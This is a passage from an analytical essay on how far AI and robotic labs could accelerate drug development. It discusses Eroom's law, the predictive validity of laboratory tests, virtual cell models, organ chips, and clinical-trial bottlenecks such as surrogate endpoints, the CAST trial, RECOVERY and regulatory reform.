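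The tests still took weeks, so testing was now the bottleneck, though better designs reduce the amount of testing. A laboratory that needs ten working proteins has to test about 80 designs if one in eight works, but about 37 if 27% work.

A protein that sticks to its target is a long way from being a drug. One AI-led project has gone much further with rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. According to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese review of AI in medicine, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a randomised trial of 71 patients, the drug showed early signs of benefit after 12 weeks. But 16 patients dropped out, and the trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works. A phase 3 trial began in July 2026.

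These projects are good evidence that machines can do some kinds of experiments and that AI can improve the choice of what to test. They are weaker evidence about the rest of biology, because mixing liquids in wells is very well suited to robots.

### Mice, monkeys and waiting

Jacob Kimmel, who runs the ageing research company NewLimit, told the AI publication Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. He said that a factory robot repeats the same movements, whereas a biologist makes many small decisions in response to faint signals, and that no machine comes close to reproducing the human hand. Transformer's writer, a former neuroscientist, gives the examples of handling a wriggling mouse pup and feeling that an electrode is in the wrong place.

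Kimmel accepts that superintelligence and better hardware could make automated research more realistic. Researchers can also change experiments to suit the robots. Ginkgo, for example, puts every sample in a standard plate that a mechanical arm can move, so its robots don't need hands. This works well for cells and chemicals but less well for live animals, so experiments on whole bodies will probably remain expensive for longer.

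His other objection is harder to answer with engineering. Some results take a long time however many machines are available. His example is measuring how long a primate lives, which researchers can't speed up by keeping more monkeys.

Using more animals can sometimes shorten an experiment. Suppose 10% of very old monkeys die each year and a drug lowers this to 9%. By the earlier formula, researchers could detect the difference after one year with about 13,500 monkeys in each group, or 27,000 in total. Nobody has that many old monkeys available for research. Billions of robots might make it possible to breed them, but this would cause a great deal of animal suffering. Even then, a one-year study of old monkeys would not detect the benefit of a drug that has to be taken from youth.

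The forum participant's example has the same problem. Rats live for two or three years, so a system that waits for them to die before planning its next experiments gets only about four rounds in a decade. It could use measurements taken earlier in the rats' lives, but it would need to identify which ones predict lifespan.

Experiments on smaller animals are much quicker. In another online exchange, someone defending the idea of fast medical progress suggested starting with the worm *C. elegans* and with zebrafish bred to get cancer, which develop it within two to four weeks. A worm that lives for three weeks allows more than 170 rounds of experiments in ten years. Researchers would learn very quickly how to extend worms' lives, but worms have no bones, lungs or blood vessels, so the results might not apply to humans.

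### Eroom's law

Experiments became cheaper for drug companies between 1950 and 2010, but the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. By 2010, a billion dollars produced about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend *Eroom's law*, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes a trend of improvement, in which the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

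During the same period, laboratory tools improved enormously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that a chemist in the 1990s could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as before, and that reading DNA became more than a billion times faster from the 1970s onwards. Testing a collection of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Markov Bio's essay on progress in biology likewise describes how the cost of reading DNA fell steeply without a matching improvement in medicine.

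The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in young biotechnology companies, reports that Scannell has found that the trend has continued since then. About 50 new drugs are approved each year, and that number has not increased much.

Eroom's law is strong evidence against the idea that cheaper experiments automatically produce cheaper drugs. It is weaker evidence that they don't help, because costs might have risen even faster without them. Over the same period, trials became far more expensive, and each good drug that reached the market made it harder for the next one to be an improvement.

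The investor agrees with Teslo that the cost of trials is the main cause of the trend. He cites a US government estimate that work before human trials accounts for only about 7% of direct spending on a new drug, so robots that did all of that work for free would save only about 7% if drugs kept failing as often. But he remains optimistic about AI because this early work also determines which drugs enter trials. If better early work doubled the share that succeed, companies would need to test half as many drugs in trials for each approval. The plan for billions of robots therefore depends much more on choosing better drugs to test than on saving money in the laboratory.

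### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley think that drug companies have become less productive because their laboratory tests now predict less accurately what happens in patients. In their model of drug discovery, this decline in accuracy could cancel out huge gains in speed.

In the model, every candidate drug has two scores, one in a laboratory test and one in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A company keeps the candidates with the best laboratory scores. The chance that one of these works in patients is

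share of all candidates that pass the test and work in patients ÷ share of all candidates that pass the test.

If scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, a candidate's expected score in patients is its laboratory score multiplied by the test's predictive validity. A candidate that scores an outstanding 3 in a test with a validity of 0.4 should therefore score about 1.2 in patients, which is good but not exceptional, because much of its laboratory success came from features of the test that do not matter to patients.

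Scannell and Bosley examine a case in which 1% of all candidates would work in patients. The table shows how often the selected candidates would work in that case. In each column, the company tests ten times as many candidates for each one it keeps as in the column to the left.

| Predictive validity | Company keeps the best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
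| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% | 98% |

If a company's test has a validity of 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates raises its success rate from 14% to 21%. Testing the original number with a slightly better test, with a validity of 0.5, raises the rate to 23%. When the test is very poor, a larger search achieves almost nothing. A company whose test has a validity of 0.1 could test a hundred times as many candidates and succeed only 3.0% of the time, whereas raising the validity to 0.2 would give 4.6%.

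Scannell and Bosley conclude that a difference of 0.1 in validity can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold difference in the number of candidates tested. Many people in the industry would consider that difference in validity small or have no way of knowing about it.

Several mediocre tests in a row are a poor substitute for one good one. In another of their examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top-scoring tenth. With a single test that has a validity of 0.9, the company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With three tests that each correlate at 0.6 with the result in patients and with each other, it has to screen 70. A second test can even make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first test's mistakes.

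Even Ginkgo's laboratory had a mild version of this problem. Its robots screened recipes in plates with 384 small wells, and people later tried the best ones in larger tubes, which let in more oxygen. Of the six top recipes, the one that made protein most cheaply in the tubes had made the least protein in the plates. This is only an illustration, because the plate results were noisy and the six recipes differed little in the tubes. But moving from one plastic container to another is a smaller change than moving from a dish to a person. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, it made clearly visible amounts of six.

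Scannell and Bosley's model assumes that scores follow bell curves, which real scores need not do, but they often got similar results with other shapes. Their explanation of Eroom's law is more speculative. They suggest that a good laboratory model soon leads to good treatments, after which companies have less reason to work on the disease. The diseases that remain are those with poor models, which researchers keep using because they have nothing better. This fits the contrast between bacterial infections, where killing bacteria in a dish is a fairly good guide to whether a drug will work, and Alzheimer's disease, where laboratory models are poor. The explanation would be hard to prove, because hardly anyone has measured how the validity of laboratory models has changed since 1950.

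The robots still have some use. In the table, the rows for better tests show large gains from testing more candidates, so cheap experiments would be far more useful once a good test existed. A superintelligence would therefore probably put much of its effort into finding better tests.

A superintelligence would need results from patients to know whether it had found a valid laboratory test. Estimating a validity of about 0.5 to within 0.1 either way takes more than 200 drugs with known effects in people, including both failures and successes. Scannell and Bosley put the number of approved drug molecules at only about 1,000, spread over hundreds of diseases. A superintelligence could make better use of these results than people have, and it might judge a test partly by understanding how it works, but it could not get more results from patients by running the same laboratory test a billion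 times.

### Simulating a cell

Simulation would be cheaper still, because a computer could try a drug without any cells. A *virtual cell* is an AI model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or the switching off of a gene. It usually predicts how active each of the cell's genes will become. Biologists want virtual cells because there are too many possible experiments to run them all. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form some 200 million pairs, and each pair may behave differently in each type of cell.

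In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven models on data from an experiment in which biologists had boosted the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. They did no better than simple linear baselines.

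The researchers compared the AI models with a simple rule that adds the effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale. If boosting gene A doubles the activity of some third gene and boosting gene B triples it, the rule predicts that boosting both will make it six times as active. Every AI model made larger errors than this rule. The models were also no better at identifying pairs with surprising joint effects than a rule that always predicts no change. For single genes that were not boosted or suppressed in the training data, none of the models consistently predicted the effects better than the average response to boosting or suppressing other genes.

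Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got consistently better results with one approach, a simple model given data on what happened when biologists suppressed genes in a different type of cell. Training on data from millions of unaltered cells helped only slightly. This supports part of the case for robots, since the useful data came from experiments and robots could supply much more of it. But the test covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells grown in laboratories.

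Later comparisons have been slightly more favorable to the AI models. *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, also found that simple rules did about as well as established models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that the AI models do better on some newer measures of accuracy and concludes that "the jury is still out".

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and drugs, and found that how well they did depended heavily on the measure used. In one test on cells from new donors, all nine methods' predictions of the overall response had a correlation above 0.9 with the real response. But only about 35% of the 50 genes that each method predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. A drug developer usually needs to know which genes a drug affects, so the high correlation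 could be very misleading.

For drugs chemically unlike those in the training data, two of the methods predicted the direction of the important changes correctly about 81% of the time, but they predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones. More data did not always help. Adding one set of earlier experiments improved the average predictions on every measure that Mao and colleagues displayed, but adding another set from the same laboratory made them worse on every measure.

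These are early models, and AlphaFold's success is a reason not to assume that AI will struggle with biology for long. But for AI to succeed with cells, robots would first have to measure them as thoroughly as people had measured proteins before AlphaFold. Even a perfect virtual cell would predict only what happens in a cell, whereas a heart attack involves the blood, the artery wall and the immune system over many years.

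### Whether biology has first principles

A superintelligence might try to simulate the body from the laws of physics instead of learning from experiments. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that biology has no first principles like the physical laws scientists use to simulate the weather or the formation of planets. Processes in the body range from the movements of single molecules, which take a few million-billionths of a second, to ageing, which takes decades.

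One reader replied that a superintelligence could start with individual atoms. It would not have to simulate every atom, because it could use simpler models for larger structures, as weather forecasters do. It would also have far more computing power than people have today.

The reply is right that the body obeys the laws of physics, so in that sense first principles exist, but using them takes an enormous amount of computation. A human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms. Simulating one cell for a year in steps of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds would mean updating every atom about 3 × 10²² times. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ atoms per second would need about 100 billion years.

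A simulator of the body would need approximate rules for cells, tissues and organs, and researchers would have to adjust those rules until the simulated cells, tissues and organs behaved like the real ones, as weather forecasters do with their rules for clouds. But measuring everything inside a cell usually kills it, as Transformer points out, so researchers cannot watch the same cell change.

The post also says that nobody has the data to run trillions of experiments on chips. The reader answered, correctly, that people run experiments to get data, so they do not need all of it in advance. A superintelligence could begin with a crude simulation, find out where it fails and measure those parts more carefully. It would have to make those measurements in a laboratory, and the most useful ones would come from something that behaved like a human organ.

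### Organoids and organ chips

Biologists can now grow small pieces of human tissue that behave more like organs than ordinary cells in a dish do. An *organoid* is a clump of human cells, often grown from stem cells, that partly organizes itself the way an organ does. An *organ chip* is a small plastic device with channels where human cells live in flowing fluid. Both could raise predictive validity, and the best evidence so far concerns drugs that damage the liver.

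Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues used 870 liver chips to test 27 drugs whose effects were already known (*Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, 2022). Each chip contained four types of human liver cell. The people who gave the drugs and analysed the results did not know which drugs they were. The researchers, many of whom work for the chips' maker, Emulate, report that the chips flagged 87% of the toxic drugs and none of the harmless ones.

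Those percentages come from fewer drugs than the study's size suggests. *Autonomous Nanomedicine*, a 2026 review, attributes them to a comparison of 18 drugs. *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, a commentary on the work, counts 15 of the 18 as toxic, which leaves only three harmless drugs. A test that wrongly flagged half of all harmless drugs would still have a one in eight chance of clearing all three.

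Organoid studies have covered more drugs. *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances* cites a test of 238 drugs already on the market, in which liver organoids detected 88.7% of the toxic drugs and cleared 88.9% of the others. In *High-Throughput Morphological Profiling of Patient-Derived Human Liver Organoids for Hepatotoxicity Hazard Identification*, Meyer, Garcia and colleagues (2026) grew organoids from six patients whose livers had been injured by drugs and one healthy person, then used AI software to look for signs of damage in images of the organoids. The software flagged 51 of 54 toxic compounds and cleared 17 of 20 harmless ones. However, the researchers had tuned the cut-off, which may make the result look somewhat better than it would be on new drugs.

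Animal tests do worse on a roughly similar measure. According to *Autonomous Nanomedicine*, results from rodents and other species together match harm in people 71% of the time, and results from rodents alone match it 43% of the time. These figures cover harm to every part of the body, so the comparison with liver tests is loose.

A test as accurate as Meyer and colleagues' would be very useful to a company with plenty of candidate molecules. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new molecules would injure the liver. The test would correctly flag about 94 of these and wrongly flag 135 of the 900 harmless ones. If the company discarded every flagged molecule, only about six of the remaining 771 would be dangerous, or less than 1% instead of 10%. Losing 135 harmless molecules hardly matters if AI can design replacements cheaply, so cheap design and a valid test are more useful together than separately.

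Ewart and colleagues estimate that widespread use of liver chips could be worth $3 billion a year to the drug industry. But the liver is only one of the organs drugs can harm, and toxicity is not the main reason drugs fail. DeepTech cites a review that attributes about 30% of failures in human trials to toxicity and 40–50% to drugs not working well enough. If 8% of drugs succeed, as Narasimhan says, screening out in advance every drug that would fail because of toxicity would raise the success rate to about 11%.

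A drug's effectiveness is usually harder to test in a laboratory model, because the model must reproduce the disease as well as the organ. An organoid made from a patient's tumour comes fairly close, since it contains that patient's cancer cells. But Alzheimer's disease and hardened arteries develop over decades in ageing people, and tissue a few weeks old may lack whatever makes these diseases hard to treat.

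Researchers also don't know how well these models predict future results. *Autonomous Nanomedicine* found that none of the three platforms it compared had been checked against the results of later treatment in patients. Developers could check a chip by recording its prediction for every drug about to enter a trial, then comparing the predictions with the outcomes. A superintelligence with a promising model of a diseased artery would need the same check, and the failed trial of pelacarsen would give it one result to compare with the model's prediction.

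## What trials in patients still require

Novartis needed thousands of patients and about six years to get that one result. The company had to find the patients, persuade them to take part, and wait for enough of them to have heart attacks, so a laboratory robot could have saved very little of that time.

### Why experiments on people are slow

How long a trial takes depends mostly on biology. As with the old monkeys, a larger group can shorten a trial, but not if the drug itself takes years to work. If a drug slowly clears fat from arteries and prevents nothing in its first year, a one-year trial will show no benefit however many people join it.

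Recruitment depends partly on how many people have the disease and partly on how people organise trials. The physician Bess Stillman, in testimony to New Hampshire's legislature, calls finding and keeping patients the biggest bottleneck in the system. Her husband Jake, who had advanced cancer, had to make one trip for a screening appointment and another to sign consent forms. He told her he had "two, maybe three trips" left in him. This is one family's experience, but the second trip came from how the trial was organised, since he could have signed the forms at the first visit.

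Researchers also need people's consent and must avoid harming them. They could learn faster by giving untested drugs to thousands of people at once, but few people would want that. In 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, a few minutes apart, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Researchers now usually treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. They choose to wait because they cannot predict what the drug will do. A superintelligence that reliably predicted such reactions would weaken the reason for waiting.

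Regulation is the part most open to change. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should identify which uncertainty each required test resolves. Some tests resolve very little. For example, chemical analysis can often show that a *biosimilar*, a near copy of a complex biological medicine, matches the original so closely that another trial of its effectiveness would add almost nothing. But Epstein and Niazi think only a real trial can resolve the uncertainty about a drug based on an untried theory of Alzheimer's disease.

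A superintelligence could make more trials unnecessary by reliably predicting their results, but regulators would need evidence that its predictions deserved their trust.

### The exchange between Amodei and Teslo

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. He points out that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to find out whether it is worth taking. Very effective drugs get through trials sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. He thinks radical progress within a decade is possible even with a delay of about a year per drug, provided that companies test many drugs at the same time and few drugs need more than a handful of attempts.

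The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the subject with Amodei in an interview in early 2026. Amodei said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo replied to the interview in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She says Amodei forecast that trials will take one year, but Patel was the one who said "suppose it takes a year". The mistake hardly affects her argument, because Amodei's essay contains much the same figure.

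Teslo's main point is that a better drug makes a trial more likely to succeed but not much faster. Researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship fragile drugs to hospitals and wait for outcomes, and most of this takes just as long for a good drug as for a bad one.

Teslo doubts that AI can become nearly certain a drug will work without far more data from people, because most of the systems that design drugs have learned from cells and animals. She therefore wants many more small, early trials, in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body. Later trials would be more than a formality even for a drug that was almost certain to work, because it would have to show a benefit on some endpoint, which can take years in a disease that progresses slowly.

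Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good laboratory model for it, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do. About 84% of phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet she counts only two drugs in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

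Osteoporosis has the valid model that Scannell and Bosley recommend, but its trials are still slow and expensive. It is an imperfect test of Amodei's view, however. Cheap osteoporosis drugs already exist, which gives companies another reason not to develop new ones, and the new candidates are not the spectacular cures he has in mind.

In a later essay, *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), Teslo compares medicine with housing, which remains scarce and expensive for political reasons even though builders have long known how to build good homes. Amodei accepts much of this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says new drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to set standards for accepting computer predictions of doses and side effects, and for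 replacing some control groups with data on other patients.

Teslo and Amodei both want fewer delays and better surrogate endpoints. According to Transformer, they still disagree in that Teslo wants more and faster early trials in people, while Amodei wants trials to require less.

### How much a better drug shortens a trial

The earlier formula for trial size shows how far Amodei is right. The table gives the number of people needed in each group if researchers follow everyone for one year.

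| Share who would die within a year on the standard treatment | New drug prevents a fifth of deaths | New drug prevents half | New drug prevents all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 560 | 80 | 12 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 430 | 70 |
| 1% | 35,000 | 4,700 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 350,000 | 47,000 | 7,800 |

A drug that prevents every death needs a trial about 45 times smaller than a drug that prevents a fifth of them, though the formula is only rough for very small groups. The smaller trial would take less time to recruit.

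Even with the saving, the trial still needs a year of follow-up, and a drug that works slowly would need longer. The bottom row matters most for prevention, where the people taking the drug are healthy and few would die soon even without it. A trial of even a perfect drug then needs more than 15,000 people in all.

The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's own example, show both effects. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and the United States authorised it in December. Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on about 43,000 people. In the placebo group, 162 people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. With an effect this large, a few months were enough, but only because the virus was spreading quickly. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose to look for side effects. Together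 with the three weeks between doses, that is nearly three months. Approval in two months would have meant accepting less evidence about safety. That might have been justified during a pandemic, but a better vaccine would not have settled whether it was.

Regulators sometimes approve a drug before its long-term outcomes are known. Kymriah treats a severe form of leukaemia by reprogramming the patient's own immune cells. According to Asimov Press, which also published Teslo's reply, only 10–20% of patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment used to survive for more than five years. In a phase 2 trial of Kymriah, 82% went into complete remission, and the FDA approved the drug on that basis. Later follow-up found five-year survival of about 55–60%. So the drug's large effect saved years of waiting, as Amodei expects. But the trial came after nearly two decades of clinical studies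 of similar therapies, the kind of early experiments Teslo wants more of.

A reader commenting on Teslo's essay on the Asimov Press site imagined a drug that makes every patient with a chronic disease healthy by every measure within a few months, and thought nobody would then need 15 years of studies. This is probably true of studies to show whether the drug works. When doctors first gave insulin to children dying of diabetes in 1922, they could see within days that it helped.

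A trial of 300 patients is less convincing about safety. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. A harm that takes ten years to develop will not appear in a one-year trial of any size. A dying patient would sensibly accept these risks, but a healthy 40-year-old considering a daily pill against ageing might not.

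### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A surrogate endpoint can save more time than a better drug, because researchers no longer have to wait for the slow outcome. Lowering high blood pressure, for example, does not make a patient feel better, but large trials have shown that it prevents strokes and heart attacks. Companies therefore only have to show that a new drug lowers blood pressure, as Ellenberg (1993) explained in *Surrogate endpoints*.

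Shorter trials also save money. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) says each extra year of a trial can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because its patent is running out. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. Companies may have had other reasons to prefer blood cancers, but the study attributed the gap to the time it took to bring a drug to market.

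The best-known warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting them to prevent deaths, although nobody had shown that they did.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how researchers tested the idea. They gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and recorded their heartbeats. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure.

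The researchers stopped testing encainide and flecainide after following patients for an average of ten months, because so many more had died on the drugs than on placebo. The table shows the final death count from the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) report.

| Cause of death | 755 patients on encainide or flecainide | 743 patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
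| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. When the final report came out, the researchers still did not know how the drugs killed people. A superintelligence in 1985 might well have suspected that the extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. It would have found it much harder to work out that suppressing them with these drugs would more than double the death rate.

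Some relevant evidence existed, but nobody had published it. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial in which nine of 49 patients on a similar drug, lorcainide, died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators put this down to chance, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993. Until then, a system that had read all the published literature would have missed them. In this case the evidence was missing because of human choices, and a rule requiring companies to publish every trial might have saved many lives.

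A surrogate can mislead even when the biology behind it is sound. High blood sugar harms people with diabetes, and the drug rosiglitazone lowered it. But *Surrogate endpoints in trials* describes a later trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years and found more hospital admissions for heart failure and no reduction in cardiovascular risk. The same article cites an estimate that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%, though the estimate is imprecise and its plausible range starts at about 5%.

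### Validating a surrogate takes slow trials

To find out whether a surrogate can be trusted, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the slow outcome, so they can check whether the drugs that improved one also improved the other. Better surrogates would make trials faster, but validating them requires data from trials that ran long enough to measure the slow outcome.

In December 2025, the FDA accepted bone density at the hip as a surrogate in trials of drugs for women with osteoporosis. The evidence came from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research. Future trials can be smaller and perhaps quicker, which should ease the problem Teslo described.

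The effort took 12 years, according to a separate article by the Institute for Progress. Teslo, who made a case study of it, thinks the main obstacles were not scientific. About 15 companies held the data from their own trials, nobody had much incentive to pay for a result that every competitor could use, and the FDA's procedure was long and unclear. The original trials had to follow women for years to count their fractures, but much of the later delay was avoidable. AI could probably have done the statistics in days once the companies had shared their data.

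Ageing and the prevention of dementia are harder cases, because few of the necessary long trials have been run. AI can suggest a blood test that seems to track ageing, and cheap experiments might show which drugs change the result. Researchers would still need to learn whether people whose results improved lived longer.

A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may also fail for another. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about 35% but did not clearly reduce fractures there, and patients had more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was dense but weak. A superintelligence that invented a new kind of bone drug could not assume that the 52 old trials applied to that drug.

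### How RECOVERY made a trial cheap

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which found that dexamethasone saves lives in severe COVID-19, shows that trials can be much faster and cheaper than usual. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the plan. Within three months, they had enrolled more than 11,500 patients at about 175 hospitals.

They achieved this mostly by keeping paperwork and data collection to a minimum. Patients or their relatives signed a short consent form. A doctor entered a few facts on a website, which assigned the treatment at random. Staff completed one more short form when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days, and the researchers got much of the remaining information from existing health service records. By a commonly quoted estimate, this cost around $500 per patient, whereas commercial trials often cost tens of thousands of dollars.

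Despite its simple design, the trial showed doctors whether dexamethasone worked and which patients should get it, but this required thousands of patients. It compared 2,104 patients on the drug with 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the drug reduced deaths within 28 days from 41.4% to 29.3%. Among those on oxygen but not ventilators, deaths fell from 26.2% to 23.3%. Patients who did not need oxygen seemed to do slightly worse on the drug, though this could have been chance.

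Not every trial could copy RECOVERY. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades and knew its side effects, so the trial needed no lengthy safety checks. A trial of a new drug requires closer monitoring. But many questions about existing drugs resemble the ones RECOVERY answered, and a superintelligence that proposed new uses for old drugs could have those uses tested the same way.

### Faster early trials in Australia and China

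Teslo recommends Australia's rules for small early trials. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and the researchers then notify the national regulator without waiting for its permission. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan before the trial starts. In informal interviews, people in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, though the exact figure deserves little weight given its source.

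China has also made trials easier to start. Doctors there can often test a new therapy in a few patients with the approval of their hospital and its ethics committee, before a company applies to the national regulator. China changed its rules in 2018 so that company trials can go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 it introduced a 30-day track for some innovative drugs. The FDA's limit is 30 calendar days, so China's official review is not especially quick. Its advantage seems to come more from the small hospital trials, lower costs and big hospitals with many patients.

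In her July 2026 essay, Teslo treats China as a natural experiment. By her account, Chinese companies now supply more than half of the drugs that large Western companies license from others, up from none a decade ago. Faster trials are only one possible cause of this growth, since China also has many skilled chemists and lower wages. Early trials don't replace late ones. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that had succeeded in a Chinese trial, partly because the trial had included only patients in China.

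Quick early trials would be valuable to a superintelligence mainly as a source of data. If it could try a drug in 20 patients within weeks of designing it, it could correct its mistakes much sooner than if it had to wait a year for permission.

### Trials that test a method of design

Regulators normally approve one product at a time. This does not work for a treatment that differs for every patient, so researchers have begun to test the method that produces the treatment.

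Moderna and Merck's cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, is the most advanced example. According to DeepTech, technicians read the DNA of a patient's tumour and healthy tissue to find mutations that only the tumour has. Machine-learning software ranks the mutations by how likely the immune system is to recognise them. Moderna then makes an mRNA strand that encodes up to 34 of them, to train the patient's immune system to attack cells that carry them.

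The phase 3 trial included 1,137 patients whose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, had been completely removed by surgery. AJMC's *Moderna, Merck mRNA Cancer Vaccine Succeeds in Late-Stage Trial* (2026) reports that two-thirds were randomly assigned to receive up to nine doses of the vaccine along with about a year of pembrolizumab, a standard drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. The others received only pembrolizumab. In August 2026, the companies announced that the vaccine had significantly increased the time patients lived without the cancer returning and the time before it spread to distant parts of the body.

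The announcement did not include the size of the benefit (Practical Dermatology, *INTerpath-001*, 2026). In an earlier, smaller trial with five years of follow-up, the vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 49%, with a plausible range of 11% to 71%, according to OncLive (2026). The phase 3 researchers are still following patients to learn whether the vaccine helps them live longer.

The result is good evidence for the whole method, from reading the DNA to giving the injection. It does not show how much the software contributed, because no group received a vaccine with targets chosen another way. A superintelligence might choose better targets, and Moderna could make the new vaccines in the same factory. Regulators would then have to decide whether the 2026 trial still applied or the new software needed its own trial.

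KJ Muldoon, a baby in Pennsylvania, received an even more individualized treatment. He was born in 2024 with a mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia, which can damage the brain or kill. Doctors in Philadelphia and their collaborators designed a gene-editing therapy to correct that mutation, and made and tested it within about six months. He received the first of three doses in February 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

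Treating one patient without a comparison group can't establish how well a therapy works. But KJ's disease would not have been expected to improve by itself, and the therapy fits only his mutation, so a trial in hundreds of children was impossible.

The scientists who treated KJ know how to do the same for other children, but Teslo reports that they can't easily repeat it because manufacturing is too expensive, partly due to regulatory requirements. Under the usual approach, a therapy for a different mutation counts as a new drug that needs its own safety tests and manufacturing checks, even though most of its ingredients can stay the same. The main change is to a short piece of RNA that guides the editing enzyme to the right place in the DNA.

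In November 2025, two leading FDA officials proposed a way to approve such therapies after a developer has treated several patients in a row successfully, even if each received a different version. This would spread the cost of testing over many patients. Once regulators had accepted the method, a superintelligence could design thousands of versions. The risks would still differ between versions, because each guide RNA might also direct the enzyme to the wrong places.

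### Drugs designed with AI

According to Transformer, no drug that its makers describe as discovered by AI had reached the market by August 2026. In a 2024 count, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 trials had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four out of ten had succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but we would expect these results if AI has become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties and is no better than people at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

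Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for scarring of the lungs, is among the furthest along. In its phase 2a trial, researchers measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, a surrogate for survival. After 12 weeks, this volume had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). In the placebo group it had fallen by 20.3 millilitres, with a plausible range from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76, according to AJMC. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

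Insilico went straight from this trial to phase 3 in China, skipping the larger phase 2b trial that would normally come next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* explains. This could save a year or more if the drug works. It also makes the phase 3 trial the first real test of whether rentosertib slows the disease.

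## How far better reasoning could speed up medicine

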